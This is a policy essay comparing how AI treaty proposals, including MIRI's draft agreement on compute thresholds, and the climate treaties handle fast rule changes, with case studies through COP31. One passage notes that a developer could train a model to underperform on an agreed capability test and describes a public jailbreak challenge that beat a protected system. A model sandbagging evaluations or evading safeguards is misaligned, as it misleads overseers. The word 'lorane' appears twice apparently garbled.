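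Small clubs would still require consensus, but among fewer states. Lucia Velasco of the Oxford Martin School proposes a core group of leading AI countries and companies on the safety of advanced systems, alongside a broader forum on public benefits. She asks, in Transformer, why an AI superpower would discuss national security with countries that have little part in developing the technology. The smaller early summits produced concrete results, including voluntary safety-testing commitments from companies in Seoul in 2024. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, argues for a different sort of club, in which middle powers combine their complementary strengths.

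A club has limited reach. Chesterman cites a 2024 UN estimate that only the seven members of the G7 had joined all seven of the most important AI initiatives, while a hundred other states had joined none. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also finds that only a few states take part continuously in the main forums. This limited reach may not matter much for rules on building frontier models if only the United States and China can build them, but it would matter if companies moved their work to countries outside the club or if more countries became able to build such models. A club that included both the United States and China would still face the rivalry that Kravik blames for the deadlock.

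Other sceptics would settle for a deal between the United States and China. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues for a narrow safety pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, which would not require mutual trust. Leicht expects such agreements only after something has gone wrong. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) similarly suggests that rapid global progress may be politically possible only in a crisis. Leicht points to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which came once Britain could no longer afford the naval arms race, and to the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which dealt with one risk from one country.

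The obvious difficulty is that the harm comes before the agreement. Leicht accepts that leaders negotiating in a hurry can make serious mistakes, as at Versailles, and that the Iran deal did not last. He therefore wants experts to prepare short, practical texts in advance. But a deal made for one emergency may contain no procedure for changing it, so the next revision could have to wait for another emergency.

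Marchant prefers soft law, meaning guidelines, codes of conduct, private standards and other measures that are not directly enforceable in law. Marchant and Allenby (2017) see these informal tools as a new generation of international governance. Standards bodies can produce many standards. The International Organization for Standardization had fewer than 10,000 in 2000 and more than 19,000 by 2014. Soft law can also be enforced indirectly. Leading scientific journals, for example, publish stem cell research only if the scientists followed agreed standards.

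The weakness of soft law is enforcement. Marchant and a colleague examined 634 soft-law programmes for AI and found that about two-thirds had no public mechanism to ensure they delivered what they promised. Marchant adds that companies have less reason to follow guidelines that would reduce their profits. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a stronger version, in which an international organisation would certify states that met its standards, and certified states would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. That would give companies a commercial reason to comply, but governments would have to agree on the restrictions and keep agreeing as the standards changed. Pauwelyn and colleagues, who are sympathetic to informal rule-making, warn that its structures can become as confining as treaties.

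National law can also lag, even though it avoids international bargaining. The EU's AI Act took three years from proposal to adoption, and legislators had to add generative AI in a hurry. Marchant recalled in 2021 that some experts had insisted 15 years earlier on binding rules for nanotechnology, and the United States still had no law specific to it. Governments can move faster by executive decision, but their successors can reverse those decisions just as fast. In January 2025 the Biden administration adopted export controls on certain advanced AI models. The Trump administration, which took office that month, declined to enforce the rule and moved to rescind it.

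## The view that a smaller body should make the fast changes

Some drafters of AI treaties would give a smaller council, secretariat or expert body the power to change specified rules between conferences. This is called delegation, and it differs from what defenders and critics of treaty conferences tend to picture, which is the full conference making every change itself. The conference would still control the treaty's purposes and its red lines, such as a ban on building AI that humans could not control, while the council would set the current year's compute threshold.

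The argument for delegation is that a treaty's numerical limits go out of date faster than its purposes. Every government can expect a say in the political question of whether to ban a type of AI, and the answer should last for years. But the amount of computation needed to build that type of AI changes every few months, and estimating it is largely an empirical matter. If both go through the same procedure, governments can revise the limit only as slowly as they revise the ban. A smaller council also has fewer governments to persuade, can meet at a few days' notice, and can look at confidential test results that a company would not show to 190 delegations.

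Governments already delegate like this at home. According to *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), the EU's AI Office and the US Bureau of Industry and Security had authority to adjust the compute thresholds in their own rules. Arms control treaties also divide the work. The nuclear test-ban treaty has a conference of all parties, an elected executive council of 51 members and a technical secretariat, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a simplified procedure for technical changes.

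### Who could change what under the MIRI agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California, believes that superhuman AI built with current methods would most likely end in catastrophe. In November 2025 its governance team published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a full draft with commentary. The agreement would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require inspectors' approval for runs above 10²². Owners would have to move any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 processors into a monitored facility.

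Article III sets up an Executive Council, which at first consists only of the United States and China and acts by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body sits below it, led by a Director-General whom the council appoints for four years and can recall. The technical body may change the training thresholds, the size of cluster that needs monitoring and most other definitions, but either government can veto a change. The wording is inconsistent, because Article III has the technical body "propose" changes, while Article XIV lets it make them unless a government vetoes them. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) follows Article XIV. The difference matters when a government neither agrees nor objects, because under a veto rule the change then goes ahead.

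The Director-General can act even faster if waiting would pose a security risk. He or she may change a threshold immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it, which would require both governments to agree. Article III has no rule on whether the Director-General could issue the same change again on day 31.

The technical body would also have its own evidence. Developers would send it their code, data and planned computation before any run above 10²² operations, and under Article XIII it could test the finished models to see whether the thresholds still made sense.

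Changes to an article's purpose or to the governance structure need an amendment, but even an amendment takes effect as soon as the council reaches consensus. Other parties may recommend amendments, but the council can ignore them, and no other party has to ratify the result. The rationale in the draft is that an agreement is most responsive when few parties have to approve changes. However, Washington and Beijing could rewrite the main text in the third year without the approval of a country that joined in the second.

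All parties meet at the review conference every three years, which MIRI concedes may not be often enough. MIRI took the idea from the nuclear non-proliferation and biological weapons treaties, which are reviewed every five years, and chose a shorter interval because AI is prone to rapid shifts. Under this design, a long interval does little to delay new thresholds, since the technical body does not have to wait for the conference. It mainly delays the other governments' chance to object jointly to those thresholds.

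### A public draft with a larger council

MIRI also wrote a version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, for the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. This version has the same training thresholds but gives power to many more states.

| | November 2025 agreement | Annotated public draft |
|---|---|---|
| Full conference | Reviews the agreement every three years | Meets at least yearly, elects council members and revises annexes on the council's recommendation; also holds a review every three years |
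| Council | United States and China at first | The five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states |
| Ordinary change to a threshold | Technical body decides; either council member can veto | Secretariat proposes; council votes by majority if it has no consensus after 24 hours |
| Emergency change | Lasts 30 days, then needs council consensus | Lasts 30 days, then needs council approval, by majority if necessary |
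| Exemptions, such as for medical AI | Technical body decides; either council member can veto | Two-thirds of the council |
| Amendment | Council consensus | Acceptance by all parties, or a council recommendation that no party rejects within 90 days |
| Notice of withdrawal | 12 months | 12 months |

The public draft's council has a quorum of ten members. If only ten attended and all voted, six governments could lower the threshold for every party, even if the United States and China both voted against it. This council would be much harder to deadlock than the two-member one, but the two leading AI powers would be less likely to accept it. By contrast, any party can block an amendment for everybody, so small states have the most protection on amendments, which are the slowest kind of change under the public draft.

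### When a limit should loosen

Both MIRI texts are mainly about keeping limits tight. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, asks how states should decide that a limit on training computation can be relaxed. Finke distinguishes a relaxation condition, for raising the limit by a step, from a termination condition, for ending the agreement. Finke reviews eight earlier arms control and environmental regimes and finds that none set criteria for ending the treaty once it had achieved its goal. Their exit provisions mostly deal with states that want to leave early.

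Finke ranks four criteria for a good condition. The most important is accuracy, meaning that the condition tracks whether the danger has really fallen, even when companies are trying hard to satisfy it on paper. Second, it should leave states enough sovereignty that they are not tempted to break the agreement. Third, states should be able to verify that somebody has met it. Fourth, it should preferably have worked in earlier treaties. This ranking assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s, and that they also expect large economic gains from AI.

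| Condition for loosening the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None in the treaty | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Extraordinary events that justify withdrawal | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
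| Progress in safety research and social preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions that states write later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

No option does well on everything. Progress in preparedness is the most accurate, but nobody has agreed how to measure it. Finke therefore recommends combining several options. The limit would apply for five years while a new organisation worked out the conditions for safe further development. These would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption, and the parties would then have to accept them. If the parties could not agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

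At the threefold yearly gain in the earlier example, a compute cap left unchanged for five years would end up 243 times too high. Finke acknowledges that AI would keep improving under such a cap. The plan therefore needs someone to adjust the cap before the five years are up, as MIRI's technical body would.

A party could also withdraw at four months' notice after extraordinary events. Finke derives the figure from a scenario in which a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips to train a model at the limit and starts building a data centre. The fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about four months. A party that gave notice when construction began would be free to train larger models at about the time its rival was ready, but with a year's notice it could fall behind. Four months' notice is fairly short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements that other researchers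 had analysed. Finke would reconsider the figure if construction became faster, and would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outside country could realistically catch up.

MIRI's 12-month withdrawal period protects the states that remain in the treaty, whereas Finke's shorter period protects the departing state. During those 12 months, the departing state must hand over its large chip clusters or make them permanently inoperable, under supervision, so that it cannot start racing to develop AI as soon as it leaves.

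### Rules that change without a meeting

A treaty can go further than delegation by setting in advance how a number will change, so that nobody has to decide later. The examples below are invented, and all start from a cap of 10²⁴ operations.

Suppose the parties tie the cap to a published index of how efficiently developers use computation. The research group behind Epoch AI's *AI software progress* already tracks such gains. On 1 January each year, the treaty resets the cap:

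new cap = 10²⁴ × (index at signature ÷ index now)

If the index has risen from 100 to 300 after a year, the cap falls to 3.3 × 10²³ with no vote and no ratification. The result depends heavily on which index the parties chose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study that put the yearly gain at between twofold and sixfold, which would give a cap between 5 × 10²³ and 1.7 × 10²³. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* derives its much higher figure from the model that reached each level of capability with the least computation. On that index the cap would be 1.7 × 10²² after one year and about 2.8 × 10²⁰ at the next reset, far below the 10²² under which MIRI's agreement requires no approval.

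Better data may not settle which is right. The 60-fold estimate uses subjective weights for different levels of capability. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that measured progress depends strongly on the scale of computation and the reference point, so an index accurate for the largest training runs could be wrong for small ones. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates a several-fold gain each year but warns against trusting the specific numbers.

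The parties would also have to agree on what the number is for before a formula could update it, because its purpose determines whether it should rise or fall. A cap meant to hold capability constant must fall, while a threshold meant to catch only the few largest models must rise. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) expects such a rise in the threshold of 10²⁶ operations at which some national rules begin extra scrutiny. The largest training runs have grown about fivefold a year, so after one year a threshold that followed them would be 15 times higher than one that fell threefold from the same starting point.

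The effect of an expiring limit depends on the fallback, the rule that applies if the parties fail to agree. Suppose the cap of 10²⁴ is valid only for 2028. If the parties have not set a new one by 31 December, it halves to 5 × 10²³ for 2029, and halves again a year later. A government that wants a looser rule then has a reason to negotiate, while one that wants a tighter rule can wait. MIRI's emergency power has the opposite fallback, because the older, looser threshold returns after 30 days of disagreement. Under Finke's plan, a government that wants no limit at all could reject every proposed condition and refuse the extension. Finke also notes that companies expecting a limit to lapse could prepare to expand while it is still in force.

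The last type of automatic rule is a capability threshold, which takes effect when a model shows a specified capability. OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes such thresholds as linking AI capabilities to corresponding safeguards. Suppose the parties agree on a test of 100 AI research tasks. If any model completes 60 of them, the training cap falls from 10²⁴ to 10²³ operations two weeks later. In March a model trained with 4 × 10²³ operations completes 63, and by April nobody may train another on that scale.

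However, the model that triggered the rule still exists. MIRI therefore prefers to limit computation. Its *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that developers can count computation before they train a model but can learn what the model can do only afterwards. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) adds that tests cannot cover every risk, and would use them to calibrate a compute threshold rather than as the main trigger. Similarly, under MIRI's Article XIII, test results inform the technical body's decision but do not determine it.

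### Whether states have agreed to later changes

A council free to change the threshold for training computation would be making policy, even if the treaty put the number in an annex or a formula. A government that ratifies a treaty with a cap of 10²⁴ operations has not obviously agreed to a cap of 10²². *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which specify thresholds, and their outright bans begin anywhere from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. A thousandfold difference in training computation could decide whether a country has a frontier AI industry.

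The usual reply is that states consent to the procedure when they join, as the members of the Montreal Protocol did. This is persuasive when the council's power is narrow. For example, a treaty could let the council cut the cap by no more than a factor of three in any year, and never below 10²³ without an amendment. Each parliament would know the worst case before it voted. MIRI's agreement contains no such bounds, and its amendment rule lets two governments change even the purposes of its articles, which makes it hard to argue that members consented in advance to later changes.

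A state's silence does not solve this problem either. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, accepted in a 2014 draft that silence can count as acceptance when the circumstances call for a reaction. But that draft concerns interpretation, which cannot change one written figure into another, as with the lorane cap.

A state that dislikes a change can leave, but under MIRI's agreement it must give up its large chip clusters. Other countries may still use sanctions or, as a last resort, force if they have credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence. Finke's shorter notice period makes leaving a more realistic check on the council, but it also gives states an opportunity to threaten to leave over each new threshold.

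### Deadlock and capture

A two-member council that acts by consensus has the same problem as the full conference, because either member can block any decision. If relations between Washington and Beijing broke down, an emergency cut in the threshold would lapse after a month, perhaps when the danger was greatest. MIRI responds that both countries would have an outsized say under any workable agreement, so it is better to recognise this openly. In its commentary, it also presents the consensus rule as protection against short-term pressure to relax the thresholds.

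That protection is weaker than it looks, because a fixed cap allows more capable systems as training methods improve. MIRI proposes to address this by restricting research that makes training more efficient. If the restrictions worked, the cap would need changing less often and a deadlock would do less harm. But they would have to stop sudden advances as well as gradual ones. The commentary cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress.

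A small body is also easier for the interests it regulates to capture. MIRI estimates that the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 researchers, so the technical body would probably have to recruit from the firms it oversees. As a safeguard, the agreement gives the American and Chinese governments all the information the technical body receives, and each runs its own verification. This would help them catch a biased official, but it would do little to protect the other parties if the two governments agreed to exempt their own projects. The public draft's elected seats and two-thirds vote on exemptions guard against that better.

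### Gaming the formula

Companies cannot lobby a formula in the middle of a negotiation, but they can study it for years to find ways around it. Under an efficiency index, a developer could keep its best methods secret so that the published figure rose slowly and the cap stayed high. Under a triggered rule, it could train a model to do badly on the agreed test. Finke points out that people who wanted to keep a limit could cheat too. If the limit loosened only after a period without AI-related incidents, they could cause one.

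Honestly run tests can also give misleading results. Finke describes an AI company's trial in which people spent a total of 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers from a protected system, and nobody succeeded on all ten test questions. When the company opened a similar challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A treaty that relaxed its limits after the first result would have relaxed them too early.

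The best reply is to let the formula set the default and let a council override it. The council could correct the figure if it found that someone had manipulated the data. This brings back some of the council's problems, but the formula would still lower the cap each January if the council were deadlocked.

Any formula will before long raise a question that the conference has to decide, because the numbers in these agreements depend on one another. By MIRI's calculation, 16 H100 chips outside a monitored facility would need 730 days to reach 10²⁴ operations, which is long enough that someone might notice. If the cap fell to a third of that, they would need only about 240 days, so the permitted cluster would also have to shrink, to about five chips after one year and two after the next. MIRI warns that if this trend continued, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous,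 and it doubts that anyone could or should monitor them. A technical body could calculate when the formula would begin to cover home computers, but governments would have to decide whether inspectors should enter people's homes.

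## Climate: whether procedure or disagreement causes the delay

Governments have changed the climate treaties through new treaties, amendments and simple decisions of the Conference of the Parties (COP). Comparing how long each change took to agree with how long it then took to gain legal force can help show whether disagreement or legal procedure causes the delay.

### How states revise their climate duties

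The UN Framework Convention on Climate Change of 1992 sets general duties but no binding cap on any country's emissions. Parties amend its text much as the lorane parties would, by a three-quarters vote if consensus fails. Its annexes change by tacit acceptance, which is faster, but the convention restricts them to lists, forms and descriptive technical material, so the parties could not use them to set an emissions limit.

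The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required developed countries to cut their emissions to about 5 per cent below the 1990 level by 2012, and it listed each country's target in an annex. But the annex was as hard to change as the main text, and each country also had to consent in writing to its own new target. Targets for the years after 2012 therefore needed a negotiated amendment and another round of ratification.

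The Paris Agreement of 2015 relies instead on plans, formally called nationally determined contributions, that governments set for themselves and renew every five years. Zaki and colleagues describe this as hard on procedure and soft on substance. In 2025, the International Court of Justice narrowed governments' freedom over what the plans contain, holding that each party must do its utmost to make its plan reflect its "highest possible ambition".

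Before each round of plans, the parties assess their collective progress in a "global stocktake". The first ended in Dubai in December 2023 with a call to move away from fossil fuels and, by 2030, to triple renewable energy capacity and double the rate of efficiency improvements. Governments' next plans, which run to 2035, were due in February 2025.

A regular cycle guarantees that governments will consider revising their plans, but it can also delay their response to new evidence. Suppose scientists had published an important finding in January 2024, a month after the first stocktake. The next stocktake ends in late 2028, and the plans based on it are due in early 2030, six years after the finding. A government may strengthen its plan sooner, but the cycle doesn't require it to.

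Governments also miss the deadlines. Most of the plans due in 2025 came significantly late and were collectively too weak to meet the treaty's goals, according to the *Summary report, 10–21 November 2025* (2025) by Earth Negotiations Bulletin, an independent service that covers UN talks. In November 2026, 21 months after the deadline, a draft text by the COP31 Presidency, *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), counted 167 parties that had submitted new plans and urged the rest to follow.

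### Where the months went

The table counts time from the formal start of each negotiation, except for the loss and damage fund. That count starts with the first proposal because for decades states would not negotiate on a fund.

| Change | Start | Agreement | Months to agree | Months from agreement to effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kyoto Protocol | April 1995 | December 1997 | 32 | 86 |
| Doha Amendment to Kyoto | December 2005 | December 2012 | 84 | 97 |
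| Paris Agreement | December 2011 | December 2015 | 48 | 11 |
| Main carbon-market rules under Article 6 of Paris | December 2015 | November 2021 | 71 | 0 |
| Remaining Article 6 rules | December 2015 | November 2024 | 107 | 0 |
| Loss and damage fund | December 1991 | November 2022 | 371 | 12 |

For the three changes that needed ratification, states spent a total of 164 months agreeing and 194 months bringing the results into force. By that count, the legal steps caused slightly more than half of the delay. The individual cases cast doubt on this, because governments can also use ratification to continue the argument.

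To take effect, the Kyoto Protocol needed ratification by 55 parties, including developed countries that produced 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States, which produced 36 per cent, rejected the protocol in March 2001. The fifty-fifth party ratified in May 2002, but meeting the emissions condition then depended on Russia, which had produced 17 per cent. Russia was bargaining with the EU over joining the World Trade Organization and did not ratify until November 2004. The protocol took effect 90 days later. The emissions condition allowed Russia to delay the protocol, but Russia had its own reasons for waiting.

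The Paris Agreement had a similar double condition for taking effect, ratification by 55 parties with 55 per cent of world emissions, and states met it in under ten months. So a high ratification threshold does not by itself produce a seven-year wait. Paris also required less of governments, since none had to accept an emissions target that others had chosen. Its legal form helped too, because calling it an agreement rather than a protocol allowed the US president to join without a Senate vote, as Zaki and colleagues note.

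The Doha Amendment is the clearest case of delay caused by legal procedure. It set new Kyoto targets for 2013 to 2020 and needed acceptance by 144 of the 192 parties. It took effect on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it covered. Most parties had no target under it, so they had little reason to object or to hurry.

The amendment included a fast procedure by which a country could tighten its own target. The change would bind the country from the following January unless more than three-quarters of the parties voting objected. But the procedure had no legal force until the amendment took effect, and by then there were no years left in which to use it.

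The delay had less practical effect than the dates suggest, because the EU and its members pursued their targets under their own laws in the meantime. Disagreement had also slowed the talks and reduced participation before 2012. Negotiators took seven years to reach a text, and by then Canada had left Kyoto, and Japan, Russia and New Zealand had refused new targets.

The Article 6 rules, which govern how countries trade emission cuts, needed no ratification because the Paris Agreement left them to COP decisions. The parties meant to finish them in 2018 but failed that year and again in Madrid in 2019, mainly because they disagreed over whether a country that sold an emission cut could still count it towards its own target, and whether countries could use old credits from the Kyoto system. The pandemic delayed them by another year. The parties settled the main rules in Glasgow in 2021 and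 the rest in Baku in 2024. Although the Article 6 rules had the fewest legal steps, they took longer to negotiate than either the Kyoto Protocol or the Paris Agreement.

The loss and damage fund shows how quickly a conference can act once the objectors give way. Vanuatu, on behalf of small island states, proposed a compensation scheme in 1991, before the convention existed. Rich countries resisted for three decades, partly because they feared admitting liability, and turned down a similar proposal in Glasgow in 2021. A year later in Egypt, the EU dropped its opposition in the last days of the session, the United States followed, and the COP created the fund that weekend. The parties approved its operating rules on the first day of the next COP. The fund did not need ratification by parliaments, and contributions were voluntary. Carbon Brief found that a $20 million claim by Nepal covered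 only 0.7 per cent of the cost of its floods.

### The voting rule that states never adopted

The 1992 convention required its first COP to adopt rules of procedure by consensus. At that session, in Berlin in 1995, delegates could not agree on draft rule 42, which covers voting. Oil-exporting states wanted substantive decisions made by consensus, and some rich countries wanted the same for financial decisions. The parties still have not adopted rule 42, because any state that expects to lose votes can block it.

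Most of the effect comes before the final session, when negotiators remove whatever they expect a government to block. The draft decision in Glasgow in 2021 called for a phase-out of coal power without carbon capture, while the adopted text called for a "phasedown" and gave no deadline. *Chris Bowen should put COP voting reform on the table* (Goodfellow, 2026) uses this example to argue that the threat of a block is enough to weaken a text. Tony Goodfellow campaigns for voting at the climate talks and treats the change as a defeat. A defender of consensus could answer that consensus produced a text that mentioned coal and that major coal users accepted.

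What counts as consensus also depends on who objects and how willing the chair is to overrule them. In Copenhagen in 2009, a handful of governments objected to the main accord, and the COP "took note" of it instead of adopting it. In Cancún a year later, the chair declared consensus over Bolivia's lone objection. In Doha in 2012, the chair adopted the Kyoto amendment over Russia's objection.

Russia retaliated in Bonn the following June. With Belarus and Ukraine, it refused to approve the agenda of the Subsidiary Body for Implementation, one of the two bodies that prepare decisions for the COP, unless the agenda included an item on how the talks make decisions. The other delegations would not agree, and the body did no formal work during the two-week session. No ratification rule or legal deadline was involved. The three governments were protesting against the way a chair had interpreted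 consensus, and they could block the body's work because its agenda needed consensus too.

Agenda disputes have continued. Delegates in Bonn in June 2025 did not approve their agendas until the second day because they were arguing over trade measures and rich countries' duty to provide finance. The compromise moved the finance question to separate consultations, where it was still unresolved in November, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 14 November 2025* (2025). Governments proposed eight more items for the crowded agenda of COP30, which opened that month. The host again held its own consultations on contentious subjects, which let the session start on time but did not settle the disputes.

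### Belém and Antalya

COP30, held in Belém, Brazil, in November 2025, was the first big test of whether states would act on the Dubai stocktake. More than 80 countries, led by the United Kingdom and the EU, wanted a "roadmap" for moving away from fossil fuels, according to Health Policy Watch's *COP30 ends with plans to make more plans*. According to the US think tank C2ES, nearly 24 hours of continuous closed-door talks preceded the adoption of the main text, the Global Mutirão decision. It did not mention fossil fuels. The decision launched a voluntary programme to speed up national plans, and work on roadmaps for fossil fuels and deforestation moved outside the UN process.

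The United States sent no delegation to COP30, for the first time since 1992. Its absence removed one possible objector, but the fossil fuel wording still failed. IISD's *Challenging COP 30 Talks Elude Consensus on Fossil Fuels, Deforestation* summarises the Bulletin's explanation that delegations put more weight on national sovereignty and domestic red lines, and feared that others would impose a single approach on them. Perry World House's *Reflections from COP30* includes the view of a negotiator of the 1992 convention, who had set modest tests for the session and found that it passed one by agreeing on something, but did not produce a robust response to weak national plans.

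Countries failed to agree on scaling up emission cuts at preparatory talks in June 2026, as Carbon Brief's *Bonn climate talks* (2026) reported. COP31 opened in Antalya, Turkey, on 9 November, with Turkey holding the presidency and Australia's climate minister, Chris Bowen, leading the negotiations. The main division was visible within two days. The COP31 Presidency's *Summary of Reflections Expressed by Parties During Consultations* (2026) records the view that the main decision "should not target specific sectors or energy sources".

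The session ended on 22 November after a record 49 hours of overtime. Bowen said he could not overcome "unbridgeable red lines", according to Deccan Chronicle's *COP31 Ends In Failure As Nations Clash Over Fossil Fuels* (2026). COP31 was the first COP since 2009 to end without an overarching political text, known as a cover decision. The parties held much the same positions on fossil fuels at the end as at the start, so another week would probably have changed little.

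Observers disagree about who was to blame. *COP31 climate change conference* (European Parliament Research, 2026) says a coalition of oil exporters led by Saudi Arabia, together with Russia, blocked any wording on fossil fuels. More than 130 parties, including the EU, the United Kingdom, Panama and many small island states, then rejected a draft that lacked such wording and gave a large role to carbon capture. *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026) blames the EU for threatening to walk out. It says many developing countries would have accepted the draft despite its weakness on finance, and it disputes the claim that 130 countries backed the roadmap, because groups containing more than 100 developing countries did not support it.

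Chatterjee and Kung write for Third World Network, which is sympathetic to developing countries, and rely partly on unnamed sources. The European Parliament's researchers work for an institution on the other side of the dispute. In both accounts, however, each camp preferred no text to the text the other would accept, which is the point that matters for timing.

The same conference agreed on 36 other agenda items, according to its presidency's count, reported in Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*. For example, the parties agreed to move the Adaptation Fund, created under the Kyoto Protocol, fully under the Paris Agreement. They handled these items under the same consensus rule in the same fortnight, so the rule alone cannot explain why the main text failed. But Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) describes the results on just transitions and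 disaster support as fairly limited or procedural, so the comparison is partly between easy and hard subjects.

The parties also failed to agree on their work programme for cutting emissions or on guidance about what national plans should contain. Under draft rule 16, unfinished items go automatically onto the agenda of the next ordinary session, a year later. Meanwhile, about 80 countries signed a voluntary pledge to get 35 per cent of their final energy from electricity by 2035. They could act immediately because no one outside the group had to agree.

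### Whether voting would have helped

Papua New Guinea and Mexico proposed in 2011 that the parties amend the convention to allow a three-quarters vote as a last resort. Scholars took up the idea, including Luke Kemp in a 2016 article on majority voting in the climate talks. The proposal was still on the provisional agenda in Antalya 15 years later, and delegates put it on hold again on the first day, as Goodfellow (2026) noted in *The COP we need*. Even if three-quarters of the parties adopted and ratified the amendment, it would bind only those that accepted it, so the states most attached to consensus could refuse it.

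Other governments asked for more. Panama wanted decisions by simple majority when consensus fails, and said it would object to any decision that did not reform the current rules, according to *The COP We Need #6* (Goodfellow, 2026). Tuvalu asked for a working group on voting options. The first draft of the Antalya pact offered only a dialogue in June 2027 and consultations led by the presidencies of three successive COPs, and it still called the process "consensus based", according to *The COP we need* (Goodfellow, 2026). The pact failed, so even those consultations had no mandate from the COP. A separate agenda item on decision-making, which dates from Russia's protest in 2013, rolled over to the next session.

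Whether a text naming fossil fuels would have passed a vote in Antalya depends on the voting rule and how many governments supported it. If all 197 states in the convention voted, a simple majority would be 99 votes, two-thirds would be 132 and three-quarters would be 148. With 130 votes, the text would have passed under Panama's simple-majority rule, but fallen two votes short of two-thirds and 18 short of the three-quarters that Papua New Guinea and Mexico proposed. If more than 100 governments opposed the roadmap, as Chatterjee and Kung's account implies, it would have failed under all three rules.

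Supporters of voting can reply that its main benefit would come during the bargaining before a vote, as Fitzmaurice suggests. If Saudi Arabia had needed 49 allies to block a three-quarters majority, it might have accepted weaker wording on fossil fuels instead of insisting on no wording at all. Ralph Regenvanu, Vanuatu's climate minister, argued in Antalya that a small group of states should no longer be able to hold back everyone else.

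The strongest reason for keeping consensus is that a majority of governments may account for only a small share of the activity they want to change. The countries that backed the fossil fuel wording in Belém accounted for only 7 per cent of world fossil fuel production, according to Health Policy Watch. They could have adopted a roadmap by vote, but the main producers would have had no legal duty to follow it and less political reason to do so. Zaki and colleagues warn that slim majorities can weaken measures that depend on nearly everyone joining.

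They nevertheless recommend a mixed system for the planned UN tax convention, whose negotiators have already agreed on one. Parties must first exhaust every effort to reach consensus. If they fail, a two-thirds majority can decide matters of substance and a simple majority can decide procedure. The simple-majority vote on procedure might help the climate talks most. It would have let the 2013 Bonn session begin work without imposing a new obligation on Russia or any other party.

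Some governments would rather have less to agree on. Chatterjee and Kung report that one developing country asked the presidency in Antalya to stop producing cover decisions, and another suggested a statement by the presidency alone. Either change would keep a dispute over fossil fuels from dominating a session. But it would also remove the type of text the COP used to address fossil fuels in Dubai, so work on fossil fuels, the hardest subject, would speed up only if it happened outside the formal process.

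### How much the process has achieved

Defenders of the climate conferences point out that expected warming has fallen. The unadopted Antalya draft said the Paris Agreement "is working", citing a fall from more than 4°C in some projections made before the agreement to about 2.6°C if governments carry out their plans in full. In 2025 the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) credited the agreement with a "pivotal" role in lowering projections, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP*.

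The size of the fall in projected warming depends on the starting point. Zaki and colleagues start from a projection of 4.4°C from the early years of the convention, which gives a drop of 1.8°C. *UNEP Emissions Gap report 2025* (2025), from PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, puts projections at 3 to 3.5°C when states adopted the Paris Agreement. From that starting point, the drop to 2.6°C is between 0.4 and 0.9°C.

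It is also difficult to say how much of this would have happened anyway, because nobody can observe the same decade without the treaty. UNEP's 2026 assessment, reproduced in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), finds evidence that climate policies reduce emissions, but it also reports that solar and wind power outpaced even the most optimistic forecasts and that fossil fuel use grew more slowly than analysts had predicted. The treaty may have encouraged governments to support renewable energy, which helped bring down its cost, but governments also had other reasons to support it, such as energy security and industrial policy.

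The latest round of national plans is a narrower test, because it was the Paris cycle's main opportunity to respond to the stocktake. In UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025), projected warming under national plans fell from 2.6–2.8°C to 2.3–2.5°C in a year. Changes in method explained 0.1°C of that drop, and the US withdrawal would soon cancel another 0.1°C, so UNEP concluded that the new plans had barely changed the projection.

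Climate Action Tracker, a research group, projects warming using its own method. Its *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) finds that collective action has essentially stalled for five years. It projects warming of 2.7°C under current policies and 2.6°C if governments meet their 2030 and 2035 targets. The 2.6°C projection is unchanged from a year earlier.

UNEP calculates that emissions must fall 45 per cent between 2025 and 2035 to keep the overshoot of 1.5°C as small as possible. Governments' new plans would cut them by 11 to 15 per cent, a quarter to a third of what is needed. The cycle made most governments revise their plans without requiring a vote or an amendment, but they chose weak targets, which a faster procedure would not have prevented.

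### Which delays better drafting could remove

Drafters could have avoided most of the Doha delay. If Kyoto's targets had changed by tacit acceptance after six months, the amendment would have taken effect in mid-2013 instead of at the end of 2020, binding the same governments to the same targets. Drafters could also have brought Kyoto itself into force about 30 months sooner by leaving out the emissions condition. But that condition protected governments from limiting their industries while large competitors stayed out, and some might not have ratified without it.

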